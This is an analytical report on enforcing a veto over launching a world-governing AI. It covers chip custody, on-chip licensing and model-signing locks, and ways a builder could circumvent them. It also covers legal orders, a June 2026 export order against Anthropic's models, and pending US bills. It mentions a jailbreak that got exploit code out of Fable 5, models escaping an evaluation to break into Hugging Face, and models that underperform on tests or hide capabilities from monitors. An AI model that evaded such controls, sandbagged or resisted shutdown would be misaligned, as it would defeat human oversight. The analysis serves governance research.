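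The Thor missiles that the United States supplied to Britain in the late 1950s are a closer parallel to a launch veto. British crews operated the missiles, but the Americans kept custody of the warheads, and a launch needed one key from each country, so Britain couldn't fire them alone.

Starting in the 1960s, American engineers fitted coded locks called permissive action links to nuclear weapons, including those stationed with allies in Europe. The weapons can't be armed without the code, which the soldiers guarding them don't have. If a model's weights were encrypted, the builder could similarly hold the file without being able to use it.

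The comparison with warheads fails because weights can be copied. Each warhead has its own lock, and inspectors can see when a warhead is missing. Someone who copies decrypted weights leaves the original in place and gets a version with no lock, from which they can make many more. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, relies on more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 surveillance cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but a seal on a disk would not show whether someone had copied the weights before the disk was sealed.

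Chips are much more like nuclear equipment than weights are. Inspectors can count and seal them in the same way, and nobody can duplicate a chip by copying a file. Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, and Scher and colleagues estimate that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of them. A veto holder who can't guard both chips and weights should guard the chips first, before the builder has used them for training.

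Custody of chips even has an advantage over a missile key, because an officer can't take back a launch. A guard who has allowed a sealed test of the AI can still cut the power the next morning, as long as no copy has got out.

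## Controls built into AI chips

A lock built into AI chips could help enforce the veto by preventing them from running a forbidden model without the veto holder's approval, even though the builder would own the machines and control physical access to them. Researchers call such a lock a hardware-enabled mechanism, meaning any function built into an AI chip or its enclosure that reports on, limits or blocks what the chip does. Nobody has built one that could enforce a launch veto, though chips with some of the necessary parts are already on sale.

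### Licences that run out

The simplest design is offline licensing, which relies on digital signatures. An authority keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. Signing a file requires the private key, but anyone with the public key can check the signature. A chip that stores the public key can therefore tell a genuine licence from a forgery without contacting anyone.

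Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, sets out a minimal version:

1. Every chip has a permanent identity number. The owner sends it to the authority and asks for a licence.
2. If the authority approves, it writes a short file containing the chip's identity number, a serial number for the licence, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. It signs the file with its private key.
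3. The owner loads the file. The chip checks the signature, checks that the identity number is its own, and checks that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has already used.
4. If a check fails, the chip does no work. If they all succeed, the chip records the serial number and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

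Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second just under seven days.

The veto holder stops the chip by not issuing the next licence. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, point out that this is the only reliable kind of remote off switch. The owner controls what information reaches the chip, so it could block a signal to stop, but blocking a licence would only stop the chip.

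Chip companies already use similar licences commercially. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. An expired licence could also slow a chip down instead of stopping it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. That would ruin a training run, but it is too weak to enforce a launch veto, because a data centre with 100,000 unlicensed chips would still do the work of 1,000 licensed ones, and a finished model may need only 16 to run.

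The length of the licence also matters. If the builder renews week-long licences on Sunday and the launch is vetoed on Monday, its chips can run for six more days, and the launch may take only one. Shorter licences would help, but the chip must record the serial number of each one used, and Petrie estimates that an existing chip may have secure memory for only tens or hundreds. A hundred licences spread over four years would have to last about two weeks each. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to request new authorisation each time it starts up, which is more complicated but needs no record of old licences.

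The builder could also stockpile licences. Before issuing more, the authority could require attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity, state or workload, to show that the chip has used its earlier licences. A licence for a set number of clock cycles doesn't expire over time, though, so a chip that stays switched off keeps its unused licence. An expiry date would fix this, but the chip would need a clock that its owner couldn't reset.

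### Running only approved models

A builder with a licence for its ordinary business could still use it to run the forbidden model. A stricter design would attach the permission to the model itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls chips of this general kind "compliance-locked" and notes that the lock would work even in a cluster that nobody had declared. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign particular workloads as safe, such as running one model with its safeguards in place. Researchers have worked this out in much less detail than licensing, but the basic procedure would be:

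1. The builder finishes training and lets the veto holder examine the model.
2. A standard formula turns the weights into a fingerprint, a number about 78 digits long. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can in practice construct a different file that has the same one.
3. If the veto holder approves, it signs the fingerprint.
4. When someone loads a model, the chip calculates the fingerprint of the weights it has received and looks for a valid signature.
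5. If there is no valid signature, the model doesn't run.

The veto holder would block a launch by not signing. Yudkowsky's Last Judge likewise had "to say 'Yes' first", but the chip would enforce this rule without relying on the programmers to obey it. The rule would also cover a model that the company never releases, because the chip makes the same check whoever the users are.

Training doesn't fit this scheme, because the weights change constantly and nobody can sign them in advance. Petrie and colleagues imagine that most chips could run approved models without a licence, and that only developers would apply for permission to run anything else. But the builder of a world-governing AI is a developer and would have that permission. Its development chips would need short-lived licences or, better, a guarded building, as under compute custody.

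Approval also has to be easy to withdraw. Petrie and colleagues warn against irrevocable signatures, because people may discover how dangerous a model is long after they first use it. Each update to a model would have a new fingerprint, so the veto holder would have to decide whether to examine every small change or let the builder make some changes without approval.

A fingerprint check can't stop copies from running on chips that have no lock. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose that chips encrypt a model's weights before the weights leave them, so that only particular approved chips can decrypt them. This would fix the main weakness of splitting a key among several holders. If the chips had encrypted everything since the start of training, any checkpoint the builder had kept would be as useless without the key as the official weights. The key holders could also approve a short test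 without giving the builder a permanent usable copy.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and colleagues' broader proposal combines these functions in one device, called a flexHEG. A sealed enclosure holds each AI chip, its memory, and a second chip called a guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can check it against a set of rules, encrypt it, and sign statements about it.

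If someone tries to open the enclosure, a detection system erases the secrets inside, including the private key the device uses to sign statements. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The detection system is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The design would be open source, because rival states wouldn't trust a secret one. Petrie and colleagues propose that experts from each side review the design decisions together and take sample devices apart to check that they match the published documents. The states would also monitor the factories that make the parts.

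The rules are software, so the signatories can change them after the chips have been sold. Depending on the configuration, the chip's owner, a government or a quorum of states could hold that power. The devices could stop working unless they received an update every three months, for example, which would prevent an owner from keeping outdated rules. Five states could therefore require four signatures to run any model above a certain size, even if nobody had thought of a launch veto when the builder bought its chips.

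The same group could also remove the rule. David "davidad" Dalrymple, who originated the idea, wanted the first set of rules to restrict all later ones, so that no future government could add surveillance or a back door. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions. Engineers would have to define a "back door" in a formal language and write permanent software that enforced the definition without a mistake.

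A builder that wants others to trust it could put its own chips under a rule that even it couldn't cancel for a fixed period, and the chips could prove this to outsiders. For example, before training starts, a company could bind its chips for three years to run no large model that the veto holder hasn't signed. The company could not drop this commitment by rewriting a document, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, but it could wait for the commitment to expire or buy different chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest renewing each commitment well before it lapses, so that a failure to renew gives others some warning.

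### What a chip can check

A chip can measure how much computation has gone into a model. In the flexible design, each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to whatever its chip produces, and other processors add the receipts up. If three chips contribute 40, 35 and 25 units of work to a model, the final receipt can show that the total was under 120 without revealing the exact figure or how much each chip did. Receipts can also help show that no large secret training run took place. If a data centre could have done 1,000 units of work in a month and receipts for permitted jobs account for 990, any secret training run used at most 10.

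Location checks estimate how far away a chip is from how quickly it replies to a message. A server in a known place sends the chip an unpredictable message, the chip signs a reply, and the server times it. Signals travel at most about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Real networks are slower, so the estimate is rough, but several servers can usually show which country a chip is in. A long delay proves little about the chip's location, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could then assume the worst. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

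Knowing where chips are is useful for finding smuggled ones, but it reveals very little about a launch, because a builder can defy a veto using chips in its own data centre, where they are supposed to be.

Chips can't check what people intend. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI searching for flaws in a computer system, where the computation is the same whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. A chip also can't check that a model is "safe" until someone defines a precise test for safety.

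A model's goals are especially difficult to verify. A chip might be able to prove that the builder trained a model to follow a particular written constitution, but that wouldn't prove that the model learned what the builder meant. The chip could also run a standard test and sign the result, with the model hidden from the examiner and the questions hidden from the builder. This would help a veto holder by preventing the builder from submitting a tamer model or training on the answers. But Petrie and colleagues say that designing tests that still work on models trained to underperform on them is a very difficult open problem.

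This matters less for a veto than for an automatic rule, because the chip only has to check for a signature, whatever the veto holder's reasons for refusing. People still have to judge the AI's goals.

A more practical gap is that chips can check each model in a system without detecting that the models belong together, so a builder might combine models that are each under the limit into a system that exceeds it. Petrie and colleagues expect that splitting a system this way would limit how intelligent it could become, and suggest lowering the thresholds to compensate. A veto holder could also require builders to report what each model is for.

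### Twenty mechanisms and how ready they are

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, covers 20 ways of governing AI through its hardware. Seven monitor what chips do, six verify claims about them, and seven enforce rules. Ansari complains that policy papers often discuss kill switches and on-chip meters as though they were equally close to existing. The taxonomy rates each mechanism on a four-point scale.

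| Rating | What it means | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Products or working prototypes exist | 8 | Cloud billing records, inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | 7 | Location checks by software, chip registries |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | 8 | On-chip compute meters, off switches, flexible guarantees |
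| Speculative | A concept without a clear way to build it | 3 | Joint approval of training runs by several parties |

The entries add up to 26 because six mechanisms appear at two levels. Chip registries, for example, need some engineering, but analysts can already use customs data to follow shipments.

None of the eight deployable entries is a lock inside a chip. Some can restrict a builder, for example when a cloud company closes the builder's account, but that doesn't work against a builder with its own chips and finished weights. The mechanism closest to a launch veto is multiparty control, which Belfield describes as chips that start a training run only after every party has cryptographically approved it. Ansari rates it speculative because nobody has built a prototype, and lists basic open questions, such as what happens when a signatory doesn't respond.

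Ansari then asks which mechanisms would suit domestic regulation, agreements between two countries, multilateral treaties and voluntary schemes. Domestic regulators can manage with the tools at the top of the table. A treaty between rivals needs evidence that doesn't depend on trust, and most of the mechanisms that could supply it, including on-chip meters, proofs of how a model was trained, and hardware off switches, still require research. The main exception is physical inspection, which is ready now and well suited to treaties. Ansari advises governments to fund the research now instead of passing laws that assume the mechanisms already work.

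The ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work. Ansari acknowledges that there was no formal survey of experts and that chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead than the public literature shows.

Petrie was much more optimistic about licensing, and estimated in 2024 that a version in firmware, the basic software that controls a chip, could be ready within a year. But the two estimates concern different opponents. Petrie accepts that the firmware version would be vulnerable to someone who attacked the hardware, while Ansari's lower rating is for licences enforced by the hardware, which is the kind a veto on a world-governing AI needs.

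### Location tracking in law and in shipped chips

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop advanced AI chips from being smuggled into China. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on the covered chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. Both timed location checks and periodic visits by auditors would count, so a chip might comply without any new function inside it. Rehman, who has no legal background, argues that the visits should be random or at very short notice because owners could otherwise hide evidence.

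The act was not yet law in early December 2026. The Senate had put it in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Trump administration hadn't endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland, citing unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to include the act in the final bill. Congress still had to publish the text and pass the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

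In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment.

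On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). A program on the customer's servers reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). On the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, attestation also confirms that the hardware is genuine and its configuration unaltered.

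The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. One company may use about that many to train a single frontier model. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement begins or what happens to customers who ignore it.

Chips sold today can help show where they are, but they don't stop working when an outside authority objects, and the act wouldn't change that. It also covers only chips abroad, so an American company could run a forbidden model in an American data centre without breaking it. Tracking might still help a veto holder indirectly, by making it harder to assemble a secret cluster overseas and by giving Nvidia and its customers practice with attestation.

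### Could the builder get around the lock?

People with physical access to the hardware have defeated protections of this kind. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish opponents who spend little and fear discovery, those who spend heavily but want to stay hidden, and those who spend heavily and don't care who notices. A builder that has decided to defy a veto is probably in the last group, because it expects the launch to succeed before anyone can punish it.

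Ansari replies that imperfect protection is enough if it makes cheating more expensive than complying for companies and criminals, and leaves traces for inspectors if a state cheats. Nuclear inspections work this way. For a launch veto, though, traces that inspectors find a month later are useless unless the launch fails. Ansari also argues that nobody could physically alter thousands of chips one by one. That difficulty protects well against secret training, but less well against someone who needs only 16 chips to run a finished model. If the AI needs many copies to govern anything, the builder would again need thousands of chips, and Ansari's argument would largely apply.

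A builder could also get around the lock by using chips that have already been sold. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which supports hardware controls, accepts that older chips would run for years with limited guarantees or none. Petrie argues that a firmware update could add licensing to chips already in use. Nvidia's description of its H100 suggests that the chip has the necessary features, including a check that prevents it from starting with altered or outdated firmware. Governments could compel owners to install the update, or make it a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty. A builder that has finished training may not want more chips or care about its warranty, so governments would have to compel it to install the update before training ends. But if the builder trained its AI entirely on chips that encrypt the weights, old chips couldn't run it. Preventing anyone from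 training such an AI on chips without encryption is therefore more urgent than replacing every existing chip.

Some builders, such as Google, train their models on chips they design themselves. A company that writes its chips' firmware could write a version without the lock, and an outsider might not be able to tell. Petrie would keep licensing decisions away from chip manufacturers because of this kind of conflict of interest. Petrie and colleagues go further and propose open designs, outside tests and international supervision of the factories. Supervision is feasible because even companies that design their own chips depend on a handful of factories to make them.

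A state with its own chip factories is harder to hold to an agreement. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that it could leave gradually by going back to making chips without the lock, but they answer that leaving may not be worthwhile. In their model, leaving isn't worthwhile if a state that leaves has at most a 75% chance of winning the resulting race, the race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and victory is no more than about 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. If defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, leaving at those limits is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for staying. But here the winner would gain lasting authority over the world. A government that thought this twice as good as the status quo would value leaving at 1.35 at the same odds, so it would leave.

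The lock may also come too late. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for enough chips with the mechanism to come into use, and puts the total at six to eight years or more. Counting from April 2026, that means 2032 to 2034 at the earliest. Governments have the leverage to demand such features because chip manufacturing is concentrated, and Ansari estimates that this concentration could erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one.

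Petrie and colleagues concede that readers who expect dangerous AI soon may find their plan too slow. They recommend starting with existing parts, such as the encryption features on current chips, ordinary locks, seals and cameras, and hope that AI programmers will speed up the rest. These early versions could help inspectors and make theft harder, but they probably wouldn't hold against the builder of a world-governing AI. If somebody finishes such an AI before 2032, the veto holder will have to rely mainly on other means.

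Finally, whoever holds the signing key could abuse it. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, calls the licence-signing key "the locus of governance authority". A government that licensed every advanced chip could cripple a rival country's industry or a political opponent's company by letting licences lapse. It could also sign licences for a world-governing AI of its own. Ansari expects many states to find such a system unacceptable because a few chip-producing countries, led by the United States, would hold most of the power.

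Petrie and colleagues offer several safeguards. Approval could require several states, which Petrie had already proposed as a precaution against a stolen key. The chips could always allow some basic uses, like a bill of rights, so that a lapsed licence wouldn't stop everything. Or the chips could only report what they do, which would give governments no new power to switch them off. Each safeguard weakens the veto in some way. A chip that only reports can't block a launch, and if the basic uses include running any small cluster, a builder with unencrypted weights could run its model on one.

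A launch veto needs much less power than a general licence, so the two could have different rules. Any one of five governments could renew an ordinary licence, so chips would shut down only if all five refused. Running a model above a certain size would need signatures from four of the five, so no government could approve its own model alone. Petrie and colleagues mention both kinds of approval rule. Combining them would make it difficult to abuse the key for blackmail or a private launch, provided the five governments were independent. If four of them were close allies with a shared AI project, they could approve its model themselves, and the lock would restrict only other builders.

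## Legal orders, licences and penalties

A government can forbid a launch without waiting for new chips. It can apply an existing law or pass a new one, and threaten the builder's managers with fines and prison. Most other means of enforcement also depend on law, because guards need legal authority to hold someone else's chips, and a government needs a statute to require a lock inside them. But a legal order alone doesn't take the weights or the machines away from the builder. Its managers can still launch, and whether they do depends on what they expect to happen if they do.

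### The legal tools

A licence requirement makes an activity illegal until an authority approves it. Silence counts as a refusal, as it did for the Last Judge, and the authority doesn't have to prove that the AI is dangerous. An article on the legal site Lawfare divides a model's life into stages, ending with training and deployment, and points out that a government could require many combinations of licences. A release licence doesn't apply to a model that the company keeps for itself. A training licence applies to every large model, released or not, but the authority has to grant it before anyone can test the model. A further licence for the first internal use outside a sealed test would let the authority judge an unreleased model after testing, provided inspectors could tell when such use had begun.

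S. 2938, a US bill by Senator Josh Hawley, resembles a release licence. It would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced AI systems and would fine companies that don't comply at least $1 million a day (Legisletter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). The bill's restriction applies to deployment in commerce, so it would barely affect a company that never sold its AI.

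An emergency order requires a named company to stop something it is doing or is about to do. It can take effect within hours, and it can cover internal use if the statute behind it allows. The statute has to define an emergency, and an official has to find that one exists, which is hard when only the company's own staff have seen the system.

An injunction is an order from a judge. American federal judges can grant a temporary one before the company has had a chance to reply, and it binds the company's officers and employees as well as anyone knowingly helping them. A judge can word it to cover a model that the company will never release. But someone has to sue and persuade the judge that the launch would probably break a law or an agreement and that harm is likely. California could try this against OpenAI under its memorandum with the company, and Florida has already asked a court to stop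 OpenAI from releasing new models without more safeguards.

Someone who disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court, and a judge can jail them until they comply, but this doesn't always work. H. Beatty Chadwick, a Pennsylvania lawyer, spent 14 years in jail because he wouldn't hand over $2.5 million in a divorce case. He said the money was gone, and the court never got it. A judge could similarly jail a chief executive who refused to reveal where a copy of the weights was, but the copy could keep running.

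Export controls restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners. They are the tool the American government has used against a frontier model, although they were not designed to stop a launch.

Fines and prison back up the other four. A company can pay a fine out of its revenue, but a manager sentenced to prison has to serve the time personally. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who wilfully violates US export controls can be imprisoned for up to 20 years. The head of a company who expects to save the world may accept that risk, but the engineers who would have to start the model may not. In the earlier example of 40 engineers, each had to be about 99% likely to refuse before a launch became unlikely, and the threat of prison might make them that likely to refuse. Staff refusals are less of an obstacle to a builder whose AI agents can start the model without help.

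### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it for defensive computer security work. Amazon researchers then got past Fable 5's safeguards by wording their requests in a particular way. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The researchers' report reached the government.

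On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reproduces the main order, which required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or making it available to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's foreign employees, and calls the step unprecedented.

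Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available.

The letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could get hold of the models, as Freifeld reported for Reuters. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern. It said it would obey but disagreed that a narrow way around the safeguards was a reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Its later tests found that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives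 signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order before it was issued and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

The government lifted the controls in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June that let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and extended this to their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also promises the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about ways around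 the safeguards, and computing capacity for joint research.

Anthropic's managers obeyed a legal order that they thought was based on a misunderstanding, and shut down their newest product within hours, without anyone entering a data centre. This is the best evidence so far that a legal order can stop an AI company whose leaders think the order is wrong. OpenAI's pauses didn't show this, because its leaders agreed with the reasons for stopping.

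However, the order came three days after the release, and a builder might need only one day to launch a world-governing AI. The government had tested the safeguards with Anthropic in the weeks before the release without objecting strongly enough to stop it. It acted only after Amazon's researchers had used the finished product. Outsiders cannot find problems this way in a model that a company never releases.

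Anthropic also lost fairly little by obeying. It lost two products for 18 days, kept selling the others, and had good reason to expect the government to change its mind. In the deterrence condition, H was small and the company's whole ordinary business was at stake. A builder that expected its AI to govern the world and faced a permanent veto would be making a very different calculation. The order also left the weights with Anthropic, which could still have let its American staff use the model while the order was in force.

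### Whether using a model is an export

The June order had a weaker legal basis than Anthropic's quick obedience suggests. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether the letter covered what Commerce claimed it did.

American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. An engineer who handles the weights probably receives the technology, since the weights are the model. A customer who only queries the model never sees the weights or the code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" isn't necessarily a release, and the rules have treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope.

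The government would probably reply that customers can extract some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to recovering source code from a finished program, which is laborious but sometimes possible. The rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs despite that possibility, so the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make something an export either.

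| Who uses the model | Is it an export, if the model is a controlled technology? |
|---|---|
| Someone abroad who receives a copy of the weights | Yes |
| A foreign engineer in the United States who works with the weights | Probably |
| A foreign customer who sends it questions over the internet | Disputed |
| An American employee who runs it in an American data centre | No |

Export law therefore applies more clearly to a company's foreign engineers than to its foreign customers. That helps a veto, because AI companies employ many foreign engineers, and losing them could slow a launch. But a builder could launch a world-governing AI using only American staff and machines, which is the case in the last row of the table. If the AI then copied itself to servers abroad, that might be an illegal export, but the launch would already have happened.

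A company could also have challenged the order in court, as one affected business did on 23 June, arguing that access to a model over the internet isn't an export. Members of Congress had already written to the Commerce Department about the order's legal basis and its effect on users inside the United States (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). If a veto rests on a doubtful reading of an old law, the builder has a respectable reason to defy it and may expect to win in court.

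### A review that companies may refuse, in theory

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It tells officials to set up a classified test of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

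Under Section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models, so the review can't legally become a licence under this order. But the clause doesn't cancel powers under other laws, such as export control.

Even if every company took part, the review would be a poor launch veto. The 30 days are counted back from when the developer plans to share the model with others, so they don't apply to a developer that plans to share it with nobody, although it may ask the government to assess a model that is still under development. The test is about hacking, so an AI could pass it and still have terrible goals. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that major developers might decline to take part, that officials might define covered models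 too narrowly, and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

Critics think the review is voluntary in name only. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites the case of OpenAI, which had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. At the government's request, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman publicly called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

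The charge seems fair as a description of June and July. Two leading companies held back a model because the government wanted them to, and the second had just seen what happened to the first. Informal pressure can therefore work for a veto holder when companies need the government's goodwill. But this system lacks the published conditions of a licence. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and kept it secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote in mid-October that it was still unpublished and that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. The terms on which Commerce lifted the June order are also open-ended. In its letter of 30 June, quoted by Spencer Fane, Commerce reserved the right to bring the controls back if "circumstances change". Spencer Fane notes that the letter provides no notice, hearing or appeal.

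### The bills compared

Several proposals would put such powers into law, but none had passed as of the latest reports. The first two in the table were introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, a few days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's models.

| Proposal | What triggers it | Who decides | Does it reach an unreleased system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | An incident that has already happened | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Doubtful |
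| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | An imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce | Probably, since an order can suspend development |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) | Developing or deploying a system that fits the definition | Congress, in advance | Yes |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) came from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It would make large AI companies maintain the ability to shut their systems down, and it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a "covered incident". Four kinds of event count:

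1. Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
3. The system hides a capability, an intention or an action from whatever is monitoring it.
4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

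The second and fourth kinds cover an AI that disobeys its builder, but not one that does what its builder wants against everybody else's wishes. The first kind might apply to the builder, because defying an order to shut down is interference with it. But the order would already have to be lawful, so some other law would have to supply the veto.

None of the four applies during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming is an attempt to make a system fail in a controlled environment. OpenAI's models were under evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI could have argued that this was testing. The government could have argued that the environment wasn't controlled, because the models had escaped from it. The bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court would have had to decide.

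The bill's scope is a bigger problem for a launch veto. It covers only companies that operate a system trained with more than $100 million worth of computing, make "such technology" available to third parties, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A builder that sells nothing is not covered. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, is such a builder because its stated plan is to make superintelligence its first product. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the rival bill, put the company's value at $32 billion.

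The bill is less clear about a company that sells one model and keeps a better one to itself. Read strictly, "such technology" means the model on sale, so the private one is exempt. But that reading would also exempt any new model, since it can't have earned anything the year before. Fable 5, for example, would have been exempt in June. A court might therefore decide that selling any model brings all of a company's large models under the bill. Congress could settle this with one sentence, which would be worth doing because the private model matters most.

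If an order did apply, it would take effect at once. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. Failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. Nothing in the bill suspends the order in the meantime. This matters for a veto because, if an appeal suspended the order, a builder could file one and launch the same day. A California report of November 2026 also favours orders that stay in force during an appeal.

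The bill orders the company to preserve the weights, presumably because investigators would need them as evidence. A company planning to start again would also need them.

The FRONTIER Act would let officials act on risk, before anyone was hurt. According to PolicyRisk, the threshold is harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. According to BillTrack50, officials could order the suspension of a model's "development or deployment", and "development" might cover a system that has never left the company. The bill would also require large developers to publish their safety plans and have them audited every year.

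According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, an order would last until the risk has passed. The company could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and a federal court could review the result. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. These orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder for Commerce to send another letter like the one in June, though it could still do so by citing foreign espionage instead.

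Officials would still have to know about the risk. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the bill gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, but the text of the AI Kill Switch Act allows 15 days. The commentary also notes that three of the four kinds of reportable incident don't require any harm, though it objects that the government would learn of many incidents and could act only on large ones. Even with a 72-hour deadline, a builder that launched in a day would finish before the report was due, and one that intended to defy a veto wouldn't send it.

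The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and in September it was still with the House committees that received it in July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The advocacy group ARI reports in *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* that the Senate Commerce Committee was also planning to take up frontier AI legislation.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, takes the simplest approach and forbids anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. Its definition covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also covers systems capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the American government. An AI able to take lasting authority over the world would fall under the second part of the definition,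 whether or not its builder meant to use it that way.

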